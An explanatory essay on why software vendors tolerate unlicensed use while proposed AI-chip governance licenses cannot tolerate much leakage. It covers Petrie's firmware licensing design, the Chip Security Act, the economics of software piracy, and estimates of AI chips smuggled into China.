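# Why commercial license enforcement tolerates leakage that AI chip governance cannot

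## How a license check works in commercial products and in proposals for AI chips

A license is permission to use a product on stated terms. Makers of software and some hardware enforce licenses with a license check, the step at which a product tests whether it has valid permission to run. AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run large AI models, generally work for anyone who plugs them in. The United States has restricted their export since October 2022, but smugglers get around the restrictions, so several researchers have proposed building a license check into the chips. Each chip would need a governance license, a time-limited or usage-limited permission approved by a public authority, and would stop or slow down without one.

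License checks in commercial products and in proposals for AI chips use much of the same machinery, but they face different opponents, and the consequences of missing someone differ. A software company that fails to stop some unlicensed users forgoes fees, often knowingly. If a government fails to stop too many unlicensed chips, the license no longer serves its purpose, though how many is too many depends on what that purpose was.

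### The commercial license

Suppose an engineering firm buys 100 licenses for a drafting program. In the simplest arrangement, the vendor sends a product key, a string of characters that someone types in at installation. Business software more often comes with a license file, a short text that lists the product, the number of machines or users, and an end date. The vendor adds a digital signature, computed from the file's contents and a secret number called a private key. The program contains the matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to create one. If the firm changes 100 to 200 in the file, the signature no longer matches the contents and the check fails.

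The program runs this check when it starts, and often again at intervals. It verifies the signature, then checks the machine and the date against the terms in the file. Some products have no file and instead request permission from the vendor's server over the internet, or from a server in the customer's office that allows only a fixed number of permissions to be in use at once.

The vendor decides what happens when a check fails. The program may stop at once, open old drawings but save no new ones, or show a reminder and carry on. Many vendors allow a grace period, during which the product keeps working after its license has lapsed or a check has failed, so that a late payment doesn't interrupt the drafting office's work. Other vendors use no technical check and rely on honor-system reporting, in which customers count and report their own use and the vendor bills them accordingly.

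Suppose the firm has 100 licenses but runs the program on 120 machines. The extra use is leakage, meaning use that continues outside the license terms. Leakage can be measured as a number of units (here 20) or as a share of all units in use (here one sixth). This much leakage can happen without anyone bypassing the license check. Under honor-system reporting, the firm can simply declare 100 machines. A grace period allows some leakage by design, because machines can keep running after their licenses lapse, and each one counts as leakage until the firm renews.

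An employee can also alter the program so that it never looks for the license file. The signature prevents forgery of the file, but it can't stop the computer's owner from changing the program, because owners can usually change any software on their machines. A license for AI chips has to deal with this weakness first, because the chip's owner may be the party the license is meant to stop.

### Petrie's license for a chip

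*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a governance license in enough detail to follow step by step. It uses offline licensing, in which the chip itself verifies a signed license file without a live connection to the issuer. Two think-tank reports had described the idea in general terms in January 2024. Petrie wanted the simplest version that a manufacturer could send to chips already in use as an update to their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device.

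The license is a small file that contains the ID of one chip, the ID of the license, and an allowance of clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor's work). A regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip then follows these steps.

1. When it starts up, or when its previous allowance runs out, the chip looks in its local memory for a license file.
2. It tests the file. The device ID has to match its own. The license ID has to be higher than that of any license it has used before. The allowance has to be a sensible number (a negative one fails), and the signature has to fit the regulator's public key, which sits in the firmware.
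3. If the file passes, the chip makes a lasting record of the license ID, adds the allowance to a usage meter, and runs normally.
4. The meter counts down as clock cycles go by. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step. If it finds no valid file, it puts out an error message asking for more licenses and does no computation until one arrives.

Each entry in the file prevents a simple way to cheat. Without a device ID, an owner could copy one license onto thousands of chips. Without a record of used licenses, an owner could reuse one license on the same chip indefinitely. Because IDs must rise, the chip can keep that record by storing only the highest ID it has accepted. This also means licenses work only in order, so once the chip has accepted license 8, it rejects license 7 even if license 7 was never used.

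Petrie chose clock cycles as the measure partly because every AI chip can already count them, and partly because they track running time, which is easy to write a rule around. The paper's example license allows 10^15 cycles. It gives no clock speed, but 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, is a fair assumption for a data-center chip, and the sum is then short:

10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

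A chip running continuously would need about 54 such licenses a year, so an owner of 10,000 chips would need more than half a million. Petrie expected owners to automate most of the work of entering them, and suggested that each chip store several licenses so that it could move from one to the next without stopping.

The chip must keep its record of used licenses where the owner cannot reset it. If the record were in ordinary flash memory, the owner could save a copy of the memory, use a license, and then restore the copy, erasing any trace of that use. Petrie prefers to keep the record in eFuses, tiny on-chip fuses that a circuit can blow but not repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. If every license blew one fuse, 100 fuses would cover 681 days of continuous running at the example allowance. For the same fuses to last five years, each license would have to permit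 about 18 days. Petrie also recommends larger allowances issued less often, but this reduces the regulator's control somewhat, because a chip that has accepted a license will run to the end of it whatever the regulator decides in the meantime.

For chips without secure memory, Petrie described a fallback in which the chip would generate a request containing random data at each start. The owner would pass the request to the regulator, who would sign it and send it back. The random data makes every request different, so an old answer can't be reused. The regulator would therefore have to be reachable every time a chip restarts.

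None of this would help if the owner could replace the firmware, as the employee in the engineering firm replaced the program. The design therefore depends on secure boot and rollback protection. With secure boot, the chip starts only if its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Rollback protection uses a counter that moves in only one direction to block older firmware, including genuine, signed versions that had no license check. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, a widely used AI chip, lists both features, and Petrie inferred that the H100 probably had what the design needed, though with some doubt about how much secure memory was free. On that basis, the paper estimated that a proof of concept would take three months of work and a sturdier version six.

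The design is stricter than the engineering firm's license because it has no grace period. It is even somewhat hard on honest owners, since a chip that loses power also loses the allowance left on its meter. An outage on the second day of the example license wastes more than five days of allowance. The design is looser in that the license file has no end date. It runs out only through use, so an owner can stockpile licenses, and Petrie suggested that regulators demand proof of use before issuing more.

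The check also doesn't establish where the chip is, so a smuggled H100 with a valid license file runs as well as a lawful one. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a user or country not permitted to have it. Today, diverted chips work for as long as they last without further approval. Under Petrie's scheme, someone would have to keep submitting false applications for them every few days or weeks. The regulator could send inspectors to the declared address and stop issuing licenses if the chips weren't there. The scheme can be no more effective than those inspections and the regulator's scrutiny of applicants.

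### A familiar technology with a different opponent

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), one of the two reports that Petrie built on, likened operating licenses for AI chips to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software. The report, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described an operating license as a security module that makes the chip's operation depend on a license key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. It noted that some commercial hardware already carries such licenses. The supporting technology is also common. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorized applications, Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

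In the same summary, CNAS warned that designers do not typically build the commercial versions to withstand "a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware". Someone who wants to cheat at a game has one computer and no reason to spend a million dollars on the attempt. A governance license may face a state adversary, meaning a government or a firm it backs that tries to run chips without permission and has large funds, laboratories and legal control of its territory. Such an adversary can buy chips to destroy in experiments and can turn inspectors away. The mechanism's success in phones and games is evidence that engineers know how to build it, but very weak evidence that it would withstand a state adversary.

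CNAS still proposed developing the mechanism, strengthening it in stages, and distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Early firmware versions would be an extra precaution on exports that were going ahead anyway to places with a high risk of diversion. The next stage would add tamper evidence, a design in which a physical attack leaves traces an inspector can find. This is enough only where inspectors can get in, so full tamper-proofing would follow for places where they seldom can. CNAS estimated that a leading firm would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to achieve adequate hardware security. Petrie likewise conceded that the firmware version remains open to physical attack without changes to the hardware, but argued for it on the grounds that repeating such an attack across thousands of chips would be costly.

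### What US law requires in December 2026

In this field, "license" can also mean the export license that exporters of advanced AI chips need from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. An export license authorizes a shipment, but the chip holds no copy of it and works the same without one. An operating license is one that the chip itself checks, and no US law in force appears to require it.

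The closest proposal before Congress is the Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Representative Huizenga (2026) offered the most recent full text on 28 June 2026, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House's annual defense bill. Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-center AI chips, and the computers built around them, that go to or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. Chips inside the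 United States are exempt.

Under Huizenga's text, a mechanism need not be electronic. Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site would qualify. So would periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips or by another body the Secretary considers reliable. "Ping-based" location checks would also qualify, as would any other method that, in the Secretary's judgment, shows with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted. The Secretary could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, and could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on US competitiveness.

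The bill has grown weaker as it has moved. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, compared the original with the committee's version of March 2026. Adding the June text gives this picture:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms on exported chips | within 180 days | within one year | within one year |
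| Duty to report failed checks and tampering | in place within 180 days | final rule within one year must include it | final rule within one year may include it |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years | within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

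The change from "must" to "may" on reporting probably matters more than the longer deadlines, which are only upper limits. If the final rule left out the reporting duty, the Act might not require an exporter whose chips failed a location check to tell anyone.

The June text also keeps a clause under which nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page in support of the bill, describes an earlier version of this clause as an explicit ban. That overstates the clause, which governs how the Act is interpreted and doesn't stop manufacturers from building in a license. The same list also provides that the Act doesn't affect the government's other export-control powers.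 But a chip that halts when its allowance reaches zero has its functionality hindered, even though nobody sent it a command to stop, so Petrie's design is outside what the Act would direct Commerce to require.

The Act is also not yet law, as far as public reports show. In mid-July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Banks's website, cited several unnamed sources who expected it to go into the Senate's version of the defense bill. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported later that month that the House had passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. On 13 November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) still listed the Act as one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate text, with the semiconductor industry's trade association opposed. Five days later,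 Rehman described it as under negotiation and expected a final text in December.

### Location checks are not licenses

Location tracking and licensing are separate mechanisms, though both would guard against smuggling. In a ping-based location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fiber cover roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that returns within one millisecond must come from a chip less than about 100 kilometers away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the accuracy at around 50 miles and adds that a chip in the wrong place would keep computing as before.

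A failed location check only gives officials information, whereas a failed license check stops the chip. CNAS treated the first as verification and the second as enforcement, and saw operating licenses as the remedy for an owner who had acquired chips illegally or refused a legally required verification. With location checks alone, officials would have to find some other way to act once they learned that a chip had moved, and they may be able to do very little if it is already in a state adversary's data center. The staff would also be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would add work for ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

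Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has begun checking the location of its chips without waiting for the Act. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the company will require "neoclouds", newer firms that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they are outside the United States. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Neither source describes a chip that stops working when it is in the wrong place.

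## Why vendors profit from leaving some unlicensed use alone

Suppose the vendor of the drafting program could stop the engineering firm's 20 unlicensed machines, along with similar overuse at every other customer. Doing so might not pay. Some of the people it stopped would buy licenses, but others would do without the program or switch to a rival's. A stricter check would also stop some customers who had paid, and it would cost money to build and run. One formula covers all of this:

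gain from a stricter check = (unlicensed users who would then buy × price) − (paying customers wrongly stopped × what the vendor loses on each) − cost of the check

A false lockout occurs when a license check stops a user who is entitled to run the product. It can cost the vendor more than a sale brings in, because the customer may need support, demand a refund or cancel years of renewals.

The numbers in this example are invented. A program has 630,000 paying users and 370,000 unlicensed ones. With a stricter license check, 10% of the unlicensed users would buy the program at $100 each. The check would cost the vendor $2.5 million and lock out 0.5% of the paying users, and each lockout would cost another $550.

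| Item | Calculation | Effect on the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| New buyers | 37,000 × $100 | +$3,700,000 |
| False lockouts | 3,150 × $550 | −$1,732,500 |
| Cost of the check | | −$2,500,000 |
| Total | | −$532,500 |

The vendor would lose about $0.5 million, even though the check caught every unlicensed user. The check would pay for itself if 11.5% of the unlicensed users bought instead of 10%, or if it locked out 0.3% of the paying users instead of 0.5%. A vendor is unlikely to know either number that precisely in advance.

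Some vendors have removed checks that annoyed paying customers. Shy and Thisse give two examples in *A Strategic Approach to Software Protection* (1999). In 1985 MicroPro announced that it was dropping copy protection from its word processor WordStar 2000 to end hardware incompatibilities and simplify installation. Ashton-Tate did the same for its popular database program dBase in 1986.

The formula assigns no value to the 333,000 people who would stop using the program and buy nothing. Much of the economics of software piracy (the usual name for unlicensed copying) is about what such people are worth to the vendor. If each of them indirectly brought in $3, the loss in the illustration would roughly triple, to $1.5 million.

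### How much software is unlicensed

The 37% in the illustration comes from *Software Management* (2018), a survey report by BSA, a trade association of software companies. It is an estimate of the share of software installed on personal computers in 2017 that had no license. This appears to be the latest worldwide figure, though it is nine years old. Rates varied widely between countries (16% in Japan and 85% in Armenia, for example). In most of the countries surveyed, at least half of the software was unlicensed.

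Nobody counts unlicensed copies directly. BSA's *Methodology* explains how the market research firm IDC infers their number:

1. IDC multiplies the number of PCs that received software during the year by the average number of programs installed on each. The average comes from a survey of more than 20,000 users in 32 countries, and IDC assigns values to the other countries by comparing them with similar ones.
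2. It divides the value of the legal software market by an average price per program, which gives the number of programs that people acquired legally. The average includes free and open-source programs.
3. It subtracts the legal programs from the total. What remains is unlicensed, and dividing it by the total gives the rate.

The result is sensitive to the average price. In a hypothetical country where a million PCs each receive ten programs and the legal market is worth $315 million, an average price of $50 means that 6.3 million of the 10 million programs are legal and the unlicensed rate is 37%. If the true average is $45, 7 million are legal and the rate is 30%. The estimate also leaves out servers, phones and tablets, and it covers programs installed during one year, so it differs slightly from leakage measured as a share of all units in use.

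The money figures are more contentious than the rates. BSA calculates the "commercial value" of unlicensed programs by multiplying their number by the average price. TorrentFreak's *PC Software Piracy Decreases Worldwide But Remains Rampant* (2018) reports that this came to $46.3 billion for 2017. Earlier reports called a similar figure a loss. Techdirt's *A Detailed Explanation Of How The BSA Misleads With Piracy Stats* objected that this counts every copy as a lost sale, although many users would have chosen something cheaper or gone without, and ignores later sales that copying leads to. The objection is sound. In the illustration above, the same method would value unlicensed use at $37 million, ten times what the stricter check would bring in from new buyers.

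The number of unlicensed users who would buy a license is harder to establish. The nearest evidence comes from music. *Piracy and the Legitimate Demand for Recorded Music* (Hui and Png, 2003) used international data on CD sales from 1994 to 1998 and found that piracy reduced demand, but by considerably less than the industry estimated. This result applies only loosely to software, because people have more reason to use the same software as others than to listen to the same music.

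Revenera, which sells tools for finding unlicensed use, has published more recent figures on software. Its *Software Piracy and License Compliance 2026 Outlook* reports a survey of 501 product leaders, conducted from April to June 2025, in which 31% called piracy a major cause of lost revenue. This figure measures suppliers' opinions, so it can't update the 37%. The previous year's edition put the worldwide "revenue opportunity" from unlicensed software at $18.7 billion, and Revenera maintains that converting unlicensed users into customers is "highly achievable" where intellectual property law is strong. Its survey also suggests that many suppliers don't look very hard. Only 31% used data sent back by their own products to detect possible unlicensed use, and 30% collected such data without analyzing it.

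### Network effects

In the simplest economic model, unlicensed copying never helps the vendor. *Digital Piracy* (Belleflamme and Peitz, 2010) reviews the theory, starting with a single seller whose customers can buy the original or make a copy. If copies are bad enough or hard enough to get, the seller can ignore them. Otherwise it can cut its price until nobody prefers a copy, or keep the price higher and let some people copy. Either way it earns less than it would if copying were impossible. The seller may still tolerate copying, but only because stopping it would cost more than the copying does. Tolerance can raise profit only if the people who copy benefit the vendor in some way.

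Unlicensed users can enlarge a program's network, which matters when the program has a network effect, meaning that each user benefits from other people using it, for instance because they can exchange files or help each other learn it. Conner and Rumelt (1991), in *Software Piracy*, added this effect to a model of a single vendor. Better protection raised both the price and the vendor's profit in the model without the effect, but could raise or lower profit once it was included. In some cases, leaving the program unprotected gave the vendor more profit and buyers a lower price. Katz (2005), in *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy*, restates that this requires a strong network effect and protection that would drive most unlicensed users away instead of turning them into buyers.

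Shy and Thisse extended the argument to two competing vendors. Half the consumers in their model value the support that comes with a paid copy, and the other half have no use for it. A buyer's benefit from a program is

s + μn − x − p

where s is the value of support (zero for half the consumers), n is the number of people using the program with or without a license, x is the distance between the program and the buyer's ideal, and p is the price. The number μ, which has to be below 0.5 for the model to work, is the strength of the network effect. Someone who copies the program pays nothing and gets no support, so the benefit is μn − x. Protection in this model is perfect and free. There are no false lockouts and the check costs nothing, which removes two of the three terms in the vendor's formula and leaves only the effect on sales.

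The model's formulas give these results for a weak and a strong network effect, if each half of the consumers counts as 1:

| μ | Both vendors' policy | Price | Buyers per vendor | Profit per vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Protect | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.20 | Leave unprotected | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.45 | Protect | 0.071 | 0.779 | 0.056 |
| 0.45 | Leave unprotected | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0.091 |

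When μ is 0.45, protection brings each vendor 56% more buyers but reduces its profit by 39%, because vendors lower their prices. If nobody can copy, a vendor can enlarge its network only by selling to people who don't need support and will pay very little. The price cut that attracts them also applies to customers who would have paid more. If copying is possible, people who don't need support join the network for free, and the vendor can charge its supported customers more for a program that many others use.

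When each vendor chooses its own policy, both protect their programs if μ, the strength of network effects, is below about 0.28. Between 0.28 and 0.40, only one does, and it earns less than the other. Above about 0.44, it is stable for both to protect or for neither to, and both vendors earn more if neither does. Shy and Thisse thought that real software markets probably had strong network effects, but acknowledged having no evidence for this. Without a measured value of μ, the model can show that a rational vendor might tolerate copying, but not how many vendors do so for this reason.

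### Word of mouth

Unlicensed users can also bring the vendor customers by recommending the program. Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1995) estimated the size of this effect in *Software piracy*, using monthly UK sales of PCs, spreadsheets and word processors from January 1987 to August 1992. In their model, some computer owners buy a program because of advertising. Others are influenced by existing users, licensed or not, and a fixed share of this second group buys the program while the rest copy it. They estimated that six of every seven users had unlicensed copies, and that these users' influence generated more than 80% of new buyers. They warned vendors that restricting unlicensed copying could significantly slow legal sales.

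The data behind these numbers contain only legal sales, and the copying is inferred from a model. *Variable marginal propensities to pirate and the diffusion of computer software* (Waters, 2013) gives the original fitted values for word processors. In that fit, 14.4% of the people who took up a program through another user's influence, or about one in seven, bought it, and an unlicensed user had as much influence as a buyer. If six of seven users are unlicensed and all users are equally influential, about 86% of the influence comes from unlicensed users. The 80% figure therefore follows largely from the six-in-seven figure and adds little independent evidence.

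Waters reanalyzed the same data with a method that also gives margins of error. The spreadsheet results strengthened the case for word of mouth, because unlicensed users were the only significant influence on new users apart from outside sources such as advertising. The word processor results did not support that case in the version Waters preferred, which assumed that copying tended to be low in months when legal sales were unexpectedly high. In that version, unlicensed users had almost no influence on new users, and copying only displaced sales.

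That result is fragile too. The preferred version fit the data only slightly better than the basic one, scoring 1286.4 against 1287.0 on a standard measure where lower is better. Another version, in which the random errors grow with the number of computers, scored 1261.1 and again attributed most of the influence to unlicensed users, although its predictions were slightly less accurate. The margins of error were wide throughout. The data give some support to the word-of-mouth argument for spreadsheets but can't settle it for word processors.

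### Unlicensed use as a discount

A large company may be willing to pay $500 for a program that a student would buy only at $20. The vendor would earn the most by charging each customer the most they would pay, which is called price discrimination. Katz argued that tolerating copies is a tacit form of price discrimination. Customers who can pay and don't want to risk a lawsuit buy at full price, while the rest use unlicensed copies for free and enlarge the program's network of users.

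Katz gives several reasons for a vendor to tolerate the student's unlicensed use rather than offer an open discount. People may resell discounted copies in markets where the price is high. Openly charging different prices may attract regulators. And if the vendor never lowers its official price, paying customers have no reason to wait for a better offer.

Free copies can also bring in money later. Once a business depends on a program, switching is expensive, and the vendor can then threaten legal action and charge for licenses, perhaps at more than the market price. Meanwhile, the free copies make it hard for a new competitor to win customers, because it can't undercut a price of zero. ITPro's *A question of piracy* describes a gentler version, in which students learn their trade on copied software at home and then expect to find the same product at work, where the employer pays.

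Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, described the strategy to business students at the University of Washington in 1998, in a conversation Fortune printed as *The Bill & Warren Show*. He said that people in China bought about three million computers a year but didn't pay for the software, and that "as long as they're going to steal it, we want them to steal ours." He expected that users would get "sort of addicted" and that Microsoft would work out how to collect within the next decade. China accounted for well under 1% of Microsoft's sales at the time, so the company was giving up very little current revenue.

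Collecting took longer than Gates expected, at least across the industry. BSA estimated that 77% of PC software in China was unlicensed in 2011 and 66% in 2017. Microsoft also tried to reduce copying sharply by requiring an activation check in Windows XP, which it released in 2001.

A vendor can tolerate some copying and still protect its product, as a model of subscription software makes clear. Haruvy, Mahajan and Prasad (2004), in *The Effect of Piracy on the Market Penetration of Subscription Software*, studied programs whose licenses expire unless the customer renews them, which makes them the closest commercial relative of a governance license. The vendor sets a price and a level of protection, which makes an unlicensed copy less useful by disabling features. A new program has no network, so a vendor that allows no copying can charge early buyers only for what the program is worth on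 its own. A vendor that allows copying can build the network first:

- Protection has to be weak enough that people would rather copy the program than do without it, even when nobody else uses it.
- Protection has to be strong enough, for the price charged, that people would rather buy than copy once everyone else is using it.

In the simplest version, where all consumers are alike, this route always earned more than preventing copying, even when protection was free. It also called for more protection, because a vendor can charge more when the copies are worse. In a later version with gradual adoption, moderate tolerance led to faster adoption and higher prices.

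### When tolerance does not pay

Haruvy and colleagues also didn't recommend tolerance under some conditions, including weak network effects, a short product life, customers who switch easily, and a vendor that puts little value on future profit. In each case, the vendor has less to gain later from a large group of users who pay nothing now.

In other models, protection is the better policy even when network effects are strong. *Network Externality and Software Piracy*, a working paper from UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, presents a model in which protection is always best for the original developer. The network effect strengthens the case for protection there, whereas for Shy and Thisse it was the reason to give protection up. The paper does not present this result as a universal rule, and concludes that the best policy depends on market structure, demand and the kind of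 competition.

*Software Piracy in the Presence of Open Source Alternatives* (Machado, Sainam and colleagues, 2017) shows how a strong network effect can justify more protection. A large network makes both the original and a good copy more attractive. In one of the paper's cases, the vendor sets protection just high enough to cancel what unlicensed users would gain from the network, and sets the price low enough that everyone buys. Protection then rises in direct proportion to the strength of the network effect. If a free, legal alternative such as an open-source office program appears, the vendor lowers both its price and its protection. People who can no longer copy the program can use the alternative instead, so fewer of them would become customers.

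Vendors can also let unlicensed copies keep working but withhold security updates from them. *Let the Pirates Patch?*, an analysis of that choice, finds that restricting updates to paying customers is best for the vendor when either the security risk is high and enforcement against piracy is weak, or consumers are strongly inclined to copy. An insecure copy is a poor substitute for a secure original, so more people have a reason to pay.

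Yet this policy may increase the number of unlicensed users. *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution* explains that a vendor whose legal version is clearly better may raise its price and accept fewer buyers. Some people who are unwilling to pay the higher price then use an unlicensed copy. The stricter policy still works for the vendor because it raises profit, whatever happens to leakage.

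These disagreements are about market conditions, and there is too little evidence to show which conditions are usual. Vendors clearly tolerate unlicensed use, but they may tolerate some of it only because it is expensive to stop. It is well established that vendors can profit from tolerating unlicensed use, but much less well established that most do.

### The vendor's loss is money

The models on both sides measure the vendor's success by profit. Shy and Thisse multiply the price by the number of buyers. Machado and colleagues subtract the cost of protection, and Haruvy and colleagues add up profits over successive periods, giving less weight to later ones. In these models, an unlicensed user can hurt the vendor only by reducing the number of buyers or the price they will pay.

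At a given price, the damage therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of lost buyers. In the illustration, each lost buyer costs the vendor $100, from the first to the thirty-thousandth. No single unlicensed user can do the vendor much harm, and the vendor can make up the loss elsewhere, such as through a higher price for corporate customers or savings on support. None of these models includes a number of unlicensed users beyond which the license has failed. If Givon and colleagues were right, British vendors of spreadsheets and word processors were doing business with leakage of about 86%.

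The vendor's formula also leaves out harm to other people. BSA says a 2017 malware attack disrupted an estimated 40,000 Chinese institutions, including universities, and shut down cash machines and payment systems at gas stations. It cites the security company F-Secure, which thought widespread use of unlicensed software had helped the attack spread. A vendor deciding whether to tolerate unlicensed copies would count such damage only if it lost customers or money as a result. A public authority issuing governance licenses would mainly count the harm that leaked chips do to other people, which need not grow in proportion to the number of chips.

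## How much leakage a governance license could bear

According to the central estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, smugglers had brought AI chips with the computing capacity of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. Few software vendors would complain about 3% leakage, since BSA estimates that 37% of programs on PCs are unlicensed. But the smuggled chips all went to China, where they made up about a third of the country's AI computing capacity.

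Both shares can be right because China's stock is much smaller than the world's. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's capacity, the world has about 22 million. If they are also a third of China's capacity, China has about 2 million. Every 1% of the world's capacity that leaks to China therefore equals about 11% of what China has.

### Why it matters who collects the leaked chips

Each unlicensed copy of a drafting program lets one more person draft, but the copies don't combine into a better program. Thousands of AI chips linked by fast networks, however, can work together to train in months a model that would take a single chip thousands of years.

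Suppose exporters ship 1,000,000 chips and 5% of them leak, which is 50,000 chips. If 50,000 hobbyists each end up with one, not much follows. If a state adversary collects them all, it has a large data center. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed in the kind of arithmetic common in training:

50,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second

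10^26 operations ÷ (2 × 10^19 per second) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

Regulators use totals of this size to identify the most capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise that threshold to 10^26. The 50,000 chips would pass the current threshold in under six days.

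A smaller leak delays the adversary without stopping it. With 1% leakage, the same 10^26 operations would take about 290 days, and with 0.1% almost eight years, by which time the chips would be obsolete. A limit meant to hold an adversary back therefore has to cap how much computing the adversary can do in a given time.

### How analysts estimate the smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI models the flow from both ends, because every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain somewhere and reach a buyer in China. The diversion model works from the supply end:

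1. Add up the public allegations from indictments and journalism in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Discount that total, because some allegations may be false or inflated and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate and applies further discounts to individual cases.
3. Divide by the detection rate, the share of diversion that ever comes to public notice. The median assumption is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a note in the same report gives 60% as the upper end).

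The estimated total depends most on the detection rate. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived, a detection rate of 25% implies a true total of 600,000. A rate of 10% implies 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% implies fewer than 190,000. Epoch AI drew on evidence from tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the estimate still relies on detection rates for other crimes.

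The allegations are also concentrated in two cases, which make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total. Nvidia has since said that it located "substantially" all of the chips in one of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). If it did, the diversion model's starting figure is too high.

The resale model estimates smuggling from sales in China, multiplying the number of gray-market sellers by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For 2025, it widened the range of sellers to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers from April to July of that year, when a US ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, increased demand for smuggled chips. Because some buyers arrange their own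 imports, Epoch AI assumed that sellers handle about 82% of the trade and scaled up the total accordingly.

The diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale model 700,000. Epoch AI blended them, with more weight on diversion, into a combined estimate of 660,000 with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The overlap between the two results is only mild confirmation, because both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap, and some of the same cases inform both models.

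Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model had smugglers using shell companies to re-export small lots bought from resellers, and setting up real cloud companies as fronts to buy large lots from server makers. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians:

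| Smuggled into China | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in number of chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation. The three estimates are also not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

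Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on press reports. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Kondi used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia (*Covert Compute*, 2026).

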